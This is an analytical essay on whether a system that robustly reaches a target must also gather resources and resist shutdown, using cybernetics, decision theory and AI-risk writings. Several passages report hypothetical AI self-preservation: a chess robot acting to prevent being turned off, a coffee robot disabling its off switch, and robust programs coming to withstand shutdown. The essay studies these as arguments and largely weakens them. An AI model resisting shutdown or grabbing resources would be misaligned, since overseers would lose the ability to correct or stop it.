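# Does reliably reaching a target imply gathering resources and resisting shutdown?

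## What is robust steering, and what is it said to imply?

Robust steering is the ability of a system to bring about one kind of outcome from many different starting points and in spite of interference. A thermostat steers the temperature of a house, a chess program steers a game toward checkmate, and an animal steers itself toward food. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a system with this ability will also tend to gather resources, keep its options open and resist shutdown, more or less whatever its target is, because these things help in most circumstances. If they are right, a machine with a harmless goal could still come into conflict with the people around it. The reasoning is not specific to machines, and much of the relevant work comes from economics, decision theory, biology and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

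### Steerers and their targets

A household thermostat is a minimal example of robust steering. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one that turns on the heating when the house falls below 70°F and the air conditioning when it rises above 74°F. In the simplest kind, two strips of different metals, welded together, bend as they warm or cool and trip a switch. Nothing in it represents the temperature as a number. As long as the equipment works, the house stays between 70 and 74 degrees in a fairly wide range of weather.

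A *steerer* is any system that brings about a particular kind of outcome across varied conditions, however it works inside. Its *target set* is the set of outcomes that count as success, which here means every state in which the house is between 70 and 74 degrees. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting conditions from which it ends up in the target set. A house at 55 degrees on a mild evening is inside the basin, but a house with no roof in January probably isn't. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system or its surroundings while it is running, such as an open window or a cold front. *Robustness* is the range of perturbations, in kind and size, that the system can undergo and still reach its target set. The thermostat is robust to weather but not to a faulty thermometer. If the reading sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running. *Retargetability* is how easily a small change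 can give the system a different target while it steers as well as before. A thermostat with a dial is highly retargetable. The researcher Alex Flint's formal definition of an "optimizing system" uses much the same concepts.

Many things end up somewhere predictable without steering. A rock rolls downhill, but it stops in the first ravine deep enough to hold it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an object that kept changing course to get around the ravines and reach the bottom would be different. There are many degrees between the two. They retell the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's account of a digger wasp that drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out again to fetch it. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected again, and he reported that this happened forty times. In another colony of the same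 species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Both wasps get the cricket home when left alone, but the second can also do it when someone keeps moving the cricket.

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Two years before the book, Soares (2023) built an argument about AI around a definition of this kind in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. In Soares's definition, an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" when it produces that outcome from many different setups and despite many kinds of obstacle. Soares illustrates this with an example credited to Yudkowsky. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an outlet, people might reasonably start to talk as though it had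 a goal, without making any strong claim about the mechanism responsible. Soares treats the property as a matter of degree. Chess programs already show a little of it, since a program that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board into checkmate.

The definition doesn't refer to minds. To apply it, an observer varies the starting conditions, puts obstacles in the way and records where the system ends up. The test is the same for a creature that feels longing and a device made of bent metal. *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the supplement to the 2025 book, repeats the disclaimer that an AI which "wants" things in this sense may or may not have anything like human feelings.

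Some computer scientists object to saying that a machine "wants" something, even as a figure of speech. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that goal-oriented behavior reflects an AI's training and is "not evidence of independent agency". This has some force against the claim that machines have desires of their own. It does not undermine the behavioral definition, since a device that follows very simple instructions, such as a thermostat, can still bring about the same result under varied conditions. But the warning about vocabulary is fair, because "wants" suggests self-regard and fear of death. A record of outcomes does not justify assuming either, and a reader who does may find a conclusion about shutdown more obvious than it is.

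Observers who infer a target from a record of outcomes can also get the target wrong. Soares imagines aliens who watch early humans and conclude that they act as though they want to spread their genes as widely as possible. When humans later invent birth control, it becomes clear that they had been steering toward good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which went together with reproduction in the ancestral environment. Soares expects something similar of trained AI systems, whose real targets may only partly overlap with the ones their designers intended.

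Soares thinks a system can hardly complete long and difficult tasks without stubbornly returning to its target after each surprise. The essay ends by arguing that once people have built a system that excels at getting past whatever blocks its plans, their attempt to switch it off is "just another obstacle".

### Where instrumental convergence comes from

The idea predates Soares's essay. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several "drives", including to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim allows that designers could counteract it.

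Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot plays no more games once someone turns it off, so it gives a very low value to any action that lets this happen. Omohundro predicts that it "will act strongly to try and prevent that". He also expects it to try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. Its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts along the way. Omohundro adds that this holds whether engineers build the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

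*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the idea its name and its usual wording. An agent has a *final* goal for its own sake and adopts an *instrumental* goal as a means. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to use the same means. In Bostrom's formulation, certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized for a wide range of final goals and situations, which implies that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Bostrom credits Omohundro but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

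Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with plane tickets. Everyone on an airplane has a ticket, but hardly anyone enjoys buying tickets; people buy them to get somewhere. The entry also argues from means back to purpose. A traveler who found metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet would guess that somebody had built them for a purpose, even without knowing which one, because moving matter and energy efficiently is useful for so many things.

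### The inference, step by step

Put in terms of steerers, with no mention of goals in anyone's head, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system reaches its target set from many starting conditions and despite many perturbations.
2. In most of those conditions, having more resources, more open options or continued operation would raise the chance that the system reaches its target set.
3. So the system will tend to secure resources, keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

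Line 1 defines a steerer. Line 2 applies a broader thesis to one system. This thesis, the *usefulness claim*, is that resources, options or continued operation would raise the chance of reaching most targets. Its support consists largely of examples, some chosen to be hard cases. Arbital considers a system whose only aim is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The system could use fortresses to protect the button and stores of energy to maintain the fortresses, even though it would seem to need almost nothing. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about one small region of space and points out that it, too, could use resources from outside, to build defenses or to compute better plans for the region. Bostrom also argues that an agent with a goal some way in the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent is still operating.

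Keeping options open is a later addition, not listed as such among Omohundro's drives or Bostrom's five entries. It was included mostly because of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in which *power* means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, not control over people.

Line 3 is about behavior. It takes the *pursuit claim*, that systems with most targets will in fact go after resources, options or continued operation, and applies it to one system. Bostrom links usefulness to pursuit with the word "implying", but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the two should be treated separately.

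The numbered version also starts from weaker assumptions than the classic papers did. Omohundro wrote about "sufficiently powerful" systems. Bostrom required sufficient intelligence, arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals. Lines 1 and 2 mention only the system's reliability and what would increase it, not intelligence, foresight or any ability to compare plans.

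### Three strengths of "implies"

Writers on the subject move between claims of quite different strength, sometimes within a few lines. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. He calls self-preservation "a logical consequence" of the fact that the robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. In the next sentence, he says the robot has "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch.

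The strongest reading is that lines 1 and 2 logically entail line 3, meaning that no possible system could satisfy the first two without satisfying the third. A single counterexample would refute this reading.

On a weaker reading, the inference describes a statistical tendency that most systems satisfying lines 1 and 2 also behave as line 3 says. A single exception does not refute this claim. Arbital says that instrumental convergence concerns "a default or a majority of cases", and that a goal such as making paperclips without superconductors will be an exception to the rule about superconductors. But "most" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to count and how. Arbital's own sketch takes all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keeps those that could serve as workable scales of value, and asks whether at least 90% of them favor a given kind of strategy. Counting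 the systems that engineers actually build might give a different answer. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, distinguishes the claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the first claim.

On the weakest reading, the system only has an incentive: it would do better at reaching its target if it had the resources or stayed in operation. It may not act on that incentive, because it may be unable to detect it or may have other aims that outweigh it. Bostrom's section on self-preservation mostly makes this weaker claim, describing agents that have "an instrumental reason" to survive and care about survival "to some degree". Omohundro has written both about what a system has reason to do and about what it will do. In the 2008 talk, he predicts what the chess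 robot will do. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that if your goal is to play good chess and you play none while off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is advice, which a given machine may or may not follow.

### Maximizing, choosing optimally and satisficing

The classic arguments also lean on a particular picture of how an agent chooses. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own ranking of outcomes. The ranking takes the form of a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number. To score an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

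V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals money, the gamble's expected utility is −5 + 10 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected utility falls to zero, so a maximizer prefers the even chance. The agent need not do this arithmetic, and economists often concede that people don't by saying that they behave *as if* maximizing.

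Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would want to remove any inconsistency in its preferences that could waste its resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. Economic theory shows that agents whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behave as if they maximize expected utility, so Omohundro expected advanced systems to become maximizers. Bostrom is less convinced, noting that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's case, still relies on the assumption that such systems maximize. In it, a rational system develops subgoals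 about resources "to maximize the expected utility."

A choice is *optimal* if no available alternative does better by the measure in use. Optimality differs from reliable success. A chess player in a lost position may find the best move and lose anyway, while a strong player facing a beginner can repeatedly make second-rate moves and still win nearly every time.

A *satisficer* accepts any option above a set threshold, its aspiration level, instead of looking for the best one. A driver who takes the first parking space within five minutes' walk is satisficing. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon in 1955. Simon was concerned that real agents lack the time and computing power to maximize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applying the textbook procedure for optimal play to chess would mean evaluating more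 positions than there are molecules in the universe. People play chess without doing this. A satisficer with a demanding threshold, such as a 99% chance of success, could be a very robust steerer. So could a system that neither maximizes nor satisfices, such as a thermostat, which compares no options.

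## Does ending up in a target set entail growth or self-protection?

On the strongest reading of the inference, the first two lines logically entail the third, so a single counterexample would refute it. Finding one is easier with an exact definition of robustly reaching a target. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives such a definition and applies it to a range of cases.

### Flint's definition

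An *optimizing system*, in Flint's sense, is a physical system that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, despite perturbations. A *configuration* is one complete arrangement of the system's matter, and the *configuration space* is the set of all possible arrangements. The target set must be small compared with the basin. A capped bottle of water fails this condition because the cap only keeps in water that is already there, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back.

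The system includes both the thing being worked on and whatever is working on it. Flint imagines a team of builders in a closed chamber with their materials, a blueprint, food and a power source. If someone comes in at night and removes a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. The chamber as a whole tends toward a state in which it contains the house on the blueprint.

A much smaller example is a program that computes the square root of two. The program stores a current estimate, x, and looks for the value that minimizes

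f(x) = (x² − 2)²

At each step it calculates the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. Starting from 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates rise slowly toward 1.41421. Suppose someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after this kind of tampering.

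Flint writes that the starting estimate can be any number, but some numbers are outside the basin. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program heads for the negative root. If they overwrite it with 23, the next estimate is about −25.5, and later ones get further and further from the answer. Flint says that all basins have an outer rim and that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies". The square-root program does nothing to widen its basin or keep away from the rim.

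A billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimizing system. If someone moves one of the balls a few inches mid-roll, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so there is no small set of final arrangements that they reach despite interference. Similarly, a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit if something knocks it into a new one.

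A ball in a valley does qualify, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball on its own will stop there, but a capable robot will lift it over. Both systems have the same target, but the one with the robot can reach it despite more kinds of interference.

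### Three measures, and two older approaches

Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, their retargetability and their *duality*, which is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides neatly, but a growing tree does not. The robot is also easy to retarget, since changing a few memory cells can make it take the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place, and one would have to edit the genes in all of a tree's cells to give it leaves of another shape. Some later theorems about power-seeking build on retargetability.

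An earlier measure, from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is based on the result instead. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. If a house could equally well be at any temperature in a 100-degree range, a thermostat that keeps it within a four-degree band exerts log₂(100/4), or about 4.6 bits. One that keeps it within a tenth-of-a-degree band exerts about 10. The higher score alone gives no reason to expect the more precise thermostat to protect itself any better.

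Flint's definition is closer to accounts of goal-directed behavior that philosophers such as Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed from about 1950. In the summary given by *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024), a system is *plastic* if it achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances "within a certain range". A falcon shows both when it reaches its prey from any part of a field and changes course when the prey moves. Plasticity corresponds roughly to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to robustness to perturbations. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) measured both properties in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient. They measured persistence as how much more likely than chance a mover is to head toward the goal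 after a disturbance, and plasticity by comparing its route with a straight path to the goal.

### Does a robust system have to gather anything?

The ball reliably reaches the bottom of the valley, though it has no fuel or stores and no way of getting any. So robustly reaching a target does not by itself entail gathering resources. The full inference also assumes that resources would help, and more fuel would not help the ball, so this example does not yet refute it.

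The tree gathers a lot of resources. Flint places it in a sealed space 100 meters on each side, with fertile soil and suitable air, and defines the target set as every arrangement in which the tree has grown to its maximum size. The tree reaches this set whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, even if it loses leaves and branches. If someone cuts through the base of the trunk, it can sprout a new one. Flint writes that no man-made system of the time could gather and use resources as flexibly in so many environments.

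Flint defines the tree's target as a large tree, and reaching it consists mostly of taking in matter, so the example is little evidence that robust systems with other targets accumulate resources. The tree does stop growing, which shows that a very robust system need not expand forever. But Flint's explanation is that a tree can move sugars only so far up and down its trunk, and it might well keep growing without that physical limit. Even a full-grown tree keeps gathering light and water to stay alive.

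An oil furnace controlled by a thermostat can keep a house between 70 and 74 degrees through cold fronts and open windows. More oil in the tank would raise the chance that the house stays warm until spring, and so would leaving the furnace switched on. But the furnace doesn't order oil or do anything to keep itself switched on. It is therefore false that a system that reliably reaches a target will always gather resources and resist shutdown when doing so would help it stay there.

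A defender might reasonably reply that a furnace that goes cold when the tank runs dry was never very robust, but this changes which perturbations count. Suppose the house needs 600 gallons of oil to get through the winter and the tank holds 250. If a truck refills the tank every few weeks, the furnace can succeed without gathering anything. If the system also has to succeed when the tank starts out nearly empty and no truck is coming, then being "robust" now includes being able to get oil or heat the house some other way.

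Even then, it only has to gather as much as it needs. If reaching the target takes an amount of fuel E, and the system starts with F, then it has to find

G = max(0, E − F)

With no deliveries, G is 350 gallons if the tank is full and 600 if it is empty. If some winters take 800 gallons, the system must be able to find up to 800, but no more unless the test includes a winter that would use more. If it can get fuel when it runs short, it also need not collect any while it has enough. Robustness to shortages therefore requires the ability to gather fuel, but not a constant tendency to gather more.

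Flint's treatment of energy shows the same dependence. Any sealed system eventually uses up its power source and decays, so on a strict reading there are no optimizing systems. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring only that the system tend toward its target up to some time T. With an outside source, the system doesn't have to find its own power, and with a finite horizon, it can start with enough to last until T. If it has to hold its target indefinitely and no outside source is assumed, it must keep drawing in energy, although a steady supply may be enough.

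Some accounts even make stopping part of pursuing a goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require "meaningful termination", in which a system registers success and moves on, persists in a way sensitive to the goal, or abandons the attempt coherently. On that view, a squirrel is no less goal-directed for stopping once it has stored enough nuts for the winter.

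### Changes to the object and changes to the machine

In Flint's valley, the robot can deal with barriers and pushes that gravity alone could not overcome. But the robot would stop working if someone cut a wire or flipped a single bit in a critical memory cell. A different small change could reverse the sign of a calculation and make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint observes that there are more ways to break this system with a microscopic change than there were with the ball alone. Similarly, a self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters the code in its memory.

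Robustness to changes in the object being worked on is therefore different from robustness to changes in the machine doing the work, such as switching it off. A system can have a great deal of one kind of robustness and almost none of the other.

A thermostat with an off switch corrects for an open window but not for being switched off. When someone opens a window, the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes an electrical contact, and the furnace comes on. When someone turns off the switch, the room also cools and the strip still closes the contact, but no current flows, so the furnace stays cold. No part of the thermostat measures the switch's position or can change it. A finer sensor and a larger furnace would make the device far better at handling weather, but it still couldn't detect or change the switch's position.

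The Watt governor, an older machine, behaves in the same way. Its weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine down. The governor can correct for a change in load, but not for its own removal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau quotes Nagel's observation that once the governor is "not hitched up to the engine", any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed.

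Researchers who measure goal-directedness usually assume that the system itself doesn't change. Lee and McShea, for example, assume that a moving object's structure stays stable, so its tendencies don't change over time. This is sensible for comparing bacteria, but it means that we can't infer from a high persistence score how a system would respond to being switched off.

Tugby discusses a related problem for attempts to define goal-directedness by what a system would do under test. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. No current would flow in a test, although the wire was live until then. Tugby argues that goal-directed behavior allows similar cases, because an obstacle can remove the tendency itself as soon as the process begins. A cat waiting for a mouse may lose interest if its owner offers salmon when the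 mouse appears. An off switch works much like Martin's device. A robot that doesn't resist being switched off may still have been steering reliably toward its target until someone pressed the switch.

A person walking toward the switch complicates the distinction between object and machine, because until they press it, they are a change in the surroundings. A robot that can lift a ball over a barrier might also be able to block the person's path. To block them because of the switch, its response to their approach would have to depend on what pressing the switch does. The thermostat has no such response, but a system that predicts the effects of events around it might.

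### Could growing robustness come to cover the off switch?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in a comment on Flint's essay. In Shah's version, a program solves a task if adding it to an environment produces an optimizing system for that task. The program performs better if the system reaches the target faster and withstands more perturbations. Shah expects people to apply increasingly general programs to more and more useful tasks. As the programs become more robust, the perturbations they withstand may include attempts to turn them off. People could then be left with powerful optimizing systems for tasks they never wanted done. Shah's argument does not assume that the programs maximize expected utility, which Shah treats as only one possible design.

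Ordinary engineering for reliability can make a system resist shutdown. Engineers build large computing services to survive failed disks and power cuts by moving work from broken machines to working ones. If an operator unplugs one machine to stop a particular job, the service may restart the job on another. This requires no concern for its own survival. The mechanism that recovers from accidents also undoes the deliberate interruption, because the service can't distinguish between them.

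But a system can become more robust to one kind of disturbance without becoming more robust to others. Practice on icy roads can make a car better at handling ice without making it better at handling corrupted memory. Engineers can build a service that survives the loss of any one machine and still stops when an authorized operator sends a shutdown command. They have to make the system treat the command differently from a fault, and they may get this wrong. Shah's argument gives a reason to expect some robust systems to be hard to turn off, but Shah said only that robustness would "possibly" extend that far.

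Shah, now head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. His remark is about whether AI systems will have targets nobody wanted, but a system with an acceptable target could still be difficult to switch off.

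### Attractors and learning

In a prize-winning review of Flint's essay for the online forum LessWrong's *2020 Review*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the definition is not especially new. A system inside its basin of attraction heads for the target set, and it still does so after any perturbation that leaves it inside the basin, so the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing. Without that phrase, the definition describes what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a set of states that a changing system tends toward from many different starting conditions. Flint acknowledges the connection.

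Kosoy's point helps show why the definition cannot settle whether a system resists shutdown. A cold house with the furnace switched off is one configuration of the system. It lies outside the basin for an ordinary thermostat, but it may lie inside for one with a switch that springs back after ten minutes. Both systems have an attractor, so having one does not determine how far the basin extends.

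Philosophers had already noticed that older accounts were this broad. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from many directions and after many pushes, so it is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables involved be independent in certain ways. Bedau argues that several versions of this approach fail. Requiring two independent restoring forces, for example, rules out a simple pendulum but not a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet. Other versions exclude real biological regulation, such as how the kidneys and muscles keep the water content of blood steady. A definition that covers marbles and pendulums can't entail that everything it covers will gather resources or protect itself.

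Kosoy's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A theory of risk based on optimizing systems alone would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions. Requiring learning narrows the field usefully, because a system that learns may discover that fuel is scarce or that a certain switch stops it from working, and respond even though no one built in a response to either.

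However, a system that can learn how to reach its target need not grow or protect itself. A learning thermostat can work out how quickly the rooms warm up in many different houses, without knowing in advance which one it will be in, and start the heating at the right time. It therefore has a limited form of the ability Kosoy describes. It still does nothing to prevent itself from being switched off, because it cannot learn what its off switch does and has no means of moving it.

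## Does keeping outcomes on target demand ever more capacity?

A furnace with a full tank doesn't need to gather more oil, but it still needs the right settings for the weather. The more kinds of disturbance a steerer faces, the more kinds of response it may need. If new kinds keep coming, a reliable steerer might have to keep adding to its abilities. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a task requires. He called the result the *law of requisite variety*, where *variety* is the number of distinguishable states or responses, often given in bits.

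### Ashby's table

Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator sees it and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wins if that outcome is in the target set.

Suppose a house would stay at 74°F in mild weather, and nine kinds of weather lower its temperature by 0 to 8 degrees. The furnace can be off, on low (which adds 3 degrees) or on high (which adds 6).

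| Drop caused by the weather | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **74** | 77 | 80 |
| 1 | **73** | 76 | 79 |
| 2 | **72** | 75 | 78 |
| 3 | 71 | **74** | 77 |
| 4 | 70 | **73** | 76 |
| 5 | 69 | **72** | 75 |
| 6 | 68 | 71 | **74** |
| 7 | 67 | 70 | **73** |
| 8 | 66 | 69 | **72** |

If the furnace is always off, the house can end up at nine different temperatures. If it follows the entries in bold, there are only three. No other choice of settings gives fewer than three, because each temperature appears only once in a column. A setting can therefore produce a given temperature in only one kind of weather, so with three settings, one temperature can cover at most three kinds of weather. In general,

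number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This holds if different disturbances give different outcomes under any fixed response. Holding the house at exactly 74 degrees would take nine settings, but three are enough if anything from 72 to 74 will do.

The formula gives a minimum, which may not be achievable. Ashby's example also has nine disturbances and three responses, with letters as outcomes, so the minimum is again three. But no choice of responses in that table gives fewer than five outcomes, because the table has five rows, no two of which share a letter. A small number of outcomes is also not enough for success. A house that is always at 40 degrees has no variety in its temperature, so Ashby requires a good thermostat to hold the temperature in the desired range as well as within close limits.

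### The law in bits

If V stands for variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Nine kinds of weather are about 3.17 bits and three settings about 1.58, which leaves at least 1.58 bits, or three temperatures.

Ashby also proves a version for disturbances that occur with different frequencies. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. With D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, the condition is now H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): to someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof takes one line:

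H(D) ≤ H(D,R) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first step holds because a pair of variables is at least as uncertain as either one alone. The middle step uses the condition. The last step holds because the uncertainty of a pair is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its parts. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The same task can look very different under the counting and entropy versions. A once-a-century blizzard adds a row to the table but almost nothing to the entropy. A steerer that has to withstand the blizzard still needs a suitable response to it, so the counting version fits robustness better.

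Ashby connects the law to a theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon showed that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry. Ashby treats disturbances as the noise, the regulator as the correction channel, and the requirement that the outcome stay constant as the message. A regulator therefore can't block more variety than it can take in and pass on. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibers that each carry 20 bits per second, for a total of 2,000. If ten dangers may each be present or absent in any second, the insect needs only 10 bits per second to tell which ones it faces.

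### Responses are not raw materials

The law concerns how many different things a regulator can do, which is only loosely connected to how much matter or energy it has. Ashby insists that the law has nothing to do with the properties of matter. No new device could overturn it, because it describes how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table.

If the number of disturbances that need separate responses rises a thousandfold and the target stays the same, the number of responses must rise a thousandfold too. That requires only about 10 more bits of capacity, since log₂(1,000) is about 10. Ten two-way switches, for example, have 1,024 combined positions.

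In the house example, dividing the same 0-to-8-degree range into 9,000 grades of weather would require a much finer dial if the temperature had to be exact, but the furnace would burn hardly any more oil. A new kind of weather that lowered the temperature by 40 degrees would add only one row to the table, but it might require a larger furnace and a second tank. So a steerer may need much more variety with almost no extra material, or the reverse.

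Physical equipment still limits which responses are available. Ashby's examples include a man who has lost an arm, an insect that cannot fly and a rudder that is stuck. A regulator without enough responses may need new equipment, which is a resource. But the law applies equally whether the regulator acquires the equipment itself or a manufacturer builds it in, and it doesn't predict that a regulator will seek what it lacks. Ashby notes that an organism that can't regulate well enough perishes, which is "an extremely common outcome".

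### When the demand grows without limit

F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn draw a much broader lesson in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001). They argue that because a system could face an unlimited variety of perturbations, we should always try to maximize its internal variety so that it is ready for anything.

Keeping outcomes on target demands ever more capacity only if new disturbances keep appearing, each needs its own response, and the target stays as narrow as before. Any fixed set of responses will then eventually fall short. If the list of disturbances is fixed, the capacity needed stops growing. A furnace with nine suitable settings can hold the house at exactly 74 degrees in all nine kinds of weather, and a tenth setting would add nothing. Even when the list grows, the capacity needed, measured in bits, may grow slowly. If the number of disturbances doubles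 every year, the regulator needs one more bit each year.

An intelligent opponent seems more likely than the weather to create an unlimited demand for capacity, because it can invent new attacks and look for ones that the regulator can't answer. Spammers do this to spam filters, and the people who maintain the filters have to keep changing them. An opponent that can only choose among the nine rows of a table is no worse than bad weather for a regulator with an answer to each. Ashby compares regulation to game theory and describes a predator and its prey taking turns to threaten and parry. A longer struggle of this kind allows more sequences of attacks, but the demand per round doesn't grow if the kinds of attack stay the same. With four kinds of attack per round, ten rounds allow more than a million sequences, or 20 bits, which is still 2 bits per round.

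Surroundings may also be simpler than they look. Ten rooms that can each be at one of nine temperatures have about 3.5 billion possible combinations, or nearly 32 bits. If all ten rooms follow the weather outside, only nine of those combinations occur. Ashby calls such a regularity a *constraint* and says discovering one can make an impossible task possible without increasing the regulator's capacity. Lowering the standard for success can have the same effect.

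Ashby writes that large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of disturbances they face, not because of their size. That variety tends to increase with size but need not. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, republished 1991), he argues that complex systems involve such large flows of information that the limit on regulation is likely to dominate the choice of strategy. In his 1956 book, he advises that an ecologist who can't control every feature of an infection should decide which ones to control, perhaps preventing outbreaks and leaving the spread alone.

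A thermostat needs very little variety in its responses because it reacts only to the temperature, whether an open window or a cold front caused the fall. New causes require no new responses unless they make the temperature fall by a different amount or at a different speed. But the thermostat can respond only once the temperature has begun to change. Ashby shows that a regulator of this kind can't be perfect, because the steadier it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about the disturbances.

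### Buffers and shelters

Passive protection reduces the demand as well. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell stops blows of many kinds without any response from the animal, with a fencer who wears no armor and must parry every thrust. To allow for this, Ashby supposes that each outcome can appear up to k times in a column:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − log₂ k

Suppose insulation makes the first three kinds of weather lower the temperature by 0 degrees, the next three by 3 and the last three by 6. Now k is 3, and the furnace's three settings can hold the house at exactly 74 degrees in all nine kinds of weather.

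Heylighen and Joslyn advise maximizing variety, but they use this term to correct the popular claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They describe a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite complex surroundings.

Such exceptions also help explain why people disagree about the law's value. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook good controllers. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook page last updated in 2025, calls it a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. Both descriptions are consistent with Ashby's own view that the law does not depend on experiment. Anyone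 applying the law has to check in each case whether its condition holds, which it does not in a well-insulated house.

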